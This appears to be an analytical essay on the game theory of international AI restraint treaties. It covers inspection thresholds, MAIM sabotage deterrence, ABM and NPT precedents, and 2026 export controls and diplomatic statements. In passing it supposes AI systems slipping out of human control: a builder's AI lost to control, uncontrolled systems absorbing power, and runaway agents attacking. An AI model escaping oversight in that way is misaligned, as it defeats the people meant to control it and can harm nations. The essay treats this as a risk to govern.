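Suppose two states each choose either to build autonomous general AI or to refrain. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
| **State builds** | 4 | 1 |

A state does better by building whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival builds. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both states build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint.

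Inspection can change the choice. Suppose the states agree on a ban, inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and the other state then builds too. The cheat gets 1 if inspectors catch it and 4 if they do not:

4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q

Restraint gives a state a payoff of 3, while cheating gives it an expected payoff of 4 − 3q, where q is the probability that inspectors detect the cheating. Restraint is better when 3 > 4 − 3q, or q > 1/3, so the ban would hold as long as inspectors caught more than a third of all cheating.

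Inspection does not help a state whose rival builds openly, because that state still gets 0 from restraint and 1 from building. But if the ban permits defensive AI, and good defences raise the payoff for restraint against a builder from 0 to 2, then restraint is the better choice in this case also.

These results conflict, however. In the original game, a state that discovers cheating gains by building too, because its payoff rises from 0 to 1. Once defences raise its payoff from 0 to 2, building in response would lower it to 1, so the cheating state may doubt that the other would respond. If the other never responded, cheating would be worth 4 however good the inspectors were. Each state would then want to be the one that builds while the other relies on its defences.

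Defences can solve this problem if they also reduce what a builder gains. They should, because a well-protected country is harder to coerce. If the payoff from building alone fell from 4 to below 3, restraint would be better whatever the rival did, even without inspectors. If it stayed at 4, the ban would need some other penalty, such as trade sanctions. With a 50% chance of detection, the sanctions would have to lower a cheating state's payoff by more than 2.

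### The assumptions behind the result

The threshold of 1/3 applies only if inspectors catch cheating before the cheating state benefits from it. If that state keeps a head start that leaves it with 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 1/2. If the head start leaves it with 3 or more, even certain detection would not make restraint the better choice. Such a head start is the main worry about AI that can improve itself quickly, because detecting the cheating a few weeks late might be too late.

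False alarms also raise the share of cheating that inspectors have to catch. Suppose that one time in five, inspectors wrongly accuse a state that is keeping its promise, and both states build as a result. Restraint is then worth 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6, and inspectors have to catch at least 47% of cheating. MIRI's draft treaty gives both countries the power to block inspections at home, which would make false alarms and missed cheating more likely.

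Most importantly, the payoff of 2 assumes that the defences hold. If failure leaves the restrained state with 0, the defences need to work more than half the time for restraint to beat building. If failure means conquest, with a payoff of −10, they need to work about 92% of the time. Disagreements about whether a country can safely hold back are often about how likely the defences are to fail and how bad failure would be.

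Jervis recommends dividing a large agreement into a series of smaller ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it has not. For example, two governments could begin with a six-month halt to automated AI research at a few declared data centres, and extend it only if the inspections went well. This would give both governments experience with inspection before they relied on it for a larger agreement, though it would not protect either from a secret laboratory.

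### Whether a narrow defence could hold

Aguirre thinks the builder's payoff is largely an illusion. Keep The Future Human argues that powerful uncontrolled systems would "absorb, rather than bestow, power", so a race between the United States and China would only decide which nation superintelligence gets first. In the game, suppose that a state building alone has a probability c of losing control of its AI, at a cost that leaves it with −10. Its expected payoff is

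4(1 − c) − 10c = 4 − 14c

which is below 3 once c exceeds about 7%. Both states would then like mutual restraint best, and would build only from fear that the other might. Jervis compares this situation to a group of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Nobody wants to leave, but anyone who suspects that another hunter will run after a rabbit has reason to run after one first. Reassurance is more useful here than punishment, because neither state wants to cheat a partner it trusts.

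Aguirre also wants the American government to launch an "Apollo project" for controllable systems. The project would develop security mechanisms for AI chips and methods for proving that features such as an off-switch work, and would use AI tools to rewrite existing software as verifiably secure code. Of these, the secure software would help the most if a rival kept building, because it would protect the country whether or not the rival signed an agreement.

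The opposing view is that no narrow defence would survive a rival's lead in general AI. The forecaster Wildeford gives the reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of another proposal. The first nation with superintelligence could use it to build still better AI, improve its hacking and battlefield strategy, and speed up military research. Together these gains might give it a decisive advantage even over countries with nuclear weapons. A defender's specialised tools stop the attacks their makers anticipated, but a much more capable general system could look for others.

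American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Jervis quotes supporters of a crash programme who warned that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb first, in 1952, and the Soviet Union caught up within about three years. Neither side conquered the other in that time. This is mildly encouraging, but a lead in AI might grow instead of shrinking, because AI, unlike a hydrogen bomb, could help design its successor.

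A government cannot know in advance whether narrow tools would protect it against general AI, but it can test this in part. It could let a leading general agent attack a copy of its power grid protected only by narrow tools, then repeat the exercise with each new model. If the defences stopped holding, the government would know that restraint had become riskier. Success against today's agents would be weak evidence that the defences would hold against superintelligence.

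### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from aggressive bids to dominate through AI by threatening to wreck the projects involved. Rivals could begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks or missile strikes. The scheme is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return.

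In the game, the threat of sabotage works much like inspection. If a wrecked project leaves its builder with a payoff of 1, the formula 4 − 3q still applies, but q is now the chance that a rival notices the project in time and wrecks it. If a rival notices 60% of projects and wrecks half of those, q is 0.3, which is slightly too low to deter anyone.

Critics doubt that rivals could reliably notice each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that governments would mostly watch chips, data centres and compute, but a better algorithm might matter more. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A false alarm could also start a war if, for example, the United States saw China stockpiling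 chips for an ordinary national cloud service, concluded that China was racing ahead, and attacked. Spying would help, but the spied-on country could not easily tell whether its rival was checking on its progress or stealing its methods.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage may not stop progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

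This reverses a lesson of nuclear deterrence. Jervis reports that some American analysts thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles, because missiles that can survive an attack need not be fired in a hurry. Under MAIM, a state that secures its data centres removes its rival's gentler means of stopping it and leaves the harsher ones. Yet every government should want to keep model weights from being stolen, and the same protection does that.

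In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable one. On this view, states will threaten sabotage anyway, and governments can only choose whether to make those threats more stable. That is a good reason to plan for such threats, but it doesn't make a rival's progress easier to observe.

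A policy of sabotaging rival states' AI projects also needs something like the split. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. A state could lower the risk of a mistaken attack by opening its narrow projects to foreign inspectors.

### A treaty that limited defences

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to limit defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each side could protect two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, so both accepted that nearly all their citizens would be undefended against those missiles.

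They did so because each deterred attack by being able to destroy the other's cities in return. A state that could protect its own cities might strike first and survive the retaliation. Jervis explains that some arms controllers therefore opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile fields, where they would protect the ability to retaliate.

This precedent is a problem for any treaty that permits AI because it is narrow and defensive. A model that only guides interceptors would qualify, yet a very good one could undermine a rival's deterrent. So could a narrow model that finds submarines. Jervis regards submarine-launched missiles as stabilising because they are hard to find, and he suggests that a peaceful state could give up the means of hunting them. AI Frontiers includes advanced missile defences among the superweapons that a superintelligence might provide,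 but an ordinary specialised system might be enough to alarm a rival.

A treaty could deal with this by listing the protective uses it permits. The list could include malware filters, vaccine design and software repair, while missile defence and submarine detection would need separate negotiations. The gun that protects one ship from conventional missiles would not raise this problem, because it cannot shield a country from nuclear attack.

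Each side could check the other's compliance with the ABM Treaty largely by satellite, since radars and launch sites are too big to hide. Even so, the treaty lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller powers. Compliance with an AI treaty would be harder to check, and a state might similarly leave to protect itself from a country that had never joined.

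### Peaceful use under inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is closer to what supporters of the split want. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and can get help doing so. The treaty does not require anyone to decide whether nuclear physics as a whole is defensive.

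The weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that much of the work it permits also helps with the work it forbids. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that power reactors and bombs rely on. Reactor fuel typically contains around 4%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Roughly three quarters of the effort needed to reach weapons grade is done by the time the uranium reaches 4%. A state with enough reactor fuel and centrifuges can therefore break out, producing material for a bomb before others have time to respond. A member may also leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

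Breakout could be much faster with AI, depending on what the treaty permits. If a state keeps a highly capable general model and promises to use it only as a chatbot, a programmer can write a scaffold and turn it into an agent in an afternoon. If the state keeps only models trained from scratch for single jobs, it would have to train a general one. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would need

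10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about a month, to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Slower connections between the chips would lengthen that time, and so would smaller data centres. Negotiators could therefore set limits by asking how much warning other states need, instead of asking only whether each permitted system is safe today.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to build any. An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep their leading general models would create a similar division. Other countries would have a reason to accept the treaty only if they could depend on getting the narrow defensive tools it permits.

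### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, would be subject to the Export Administration Regulations, according to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026). The government wanted to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), in the same week that it had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) calls the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

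Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government soon allowed "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5 and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5.

The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a general model almost at once if the model runs on computers the developer controls. But the restrictions depended on users' nationality, not on how they used the model. A foreign hospital that used Fable 5 to find flaws in its own software would have lost access along with everyone else. Governments that rely on American AI for protection now have a stronger reason to develop their own general models, which is the opposite of what the split is meant to achieve. In the game, defensive AI makes restraint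 worth 2 only for a state that can count on keeping that AI.

### Governments in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the opening of the UN General Assembly, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they say they want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

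Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, and that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally prefer a new body modelled on the IAEA.

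The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle AI, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. He also rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Aguirre wants every country to bar from its market AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Countries without leading developers would then have some influence over those that have them, because a company that built a forbidden system would lose foreign customers. A small country would gain little by doing this alone, but a bloc the size of the European Union might change a developer's plans.

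In late September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could reduce false alarms, for example by letting one government explain that an attack came from a company's runaway agents, but it doesn't commit either government to any restraint.

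China has endorsed human control in general terms. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that AI should always remain under human control, and in November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear agreement restricts one use of AI but doesn't limit which systems either country can build.

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Like the September call, the pledge covers models based on how powerful they are, whether they are tools or agents and whether or not they protect anyone.

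No government appears to have endorsed permitting narrow defensive AI while restricting autonomous general AI. The British and American bills came from individual legislators. European law comes closest, but it only adds duties for developers of general-purpose models.
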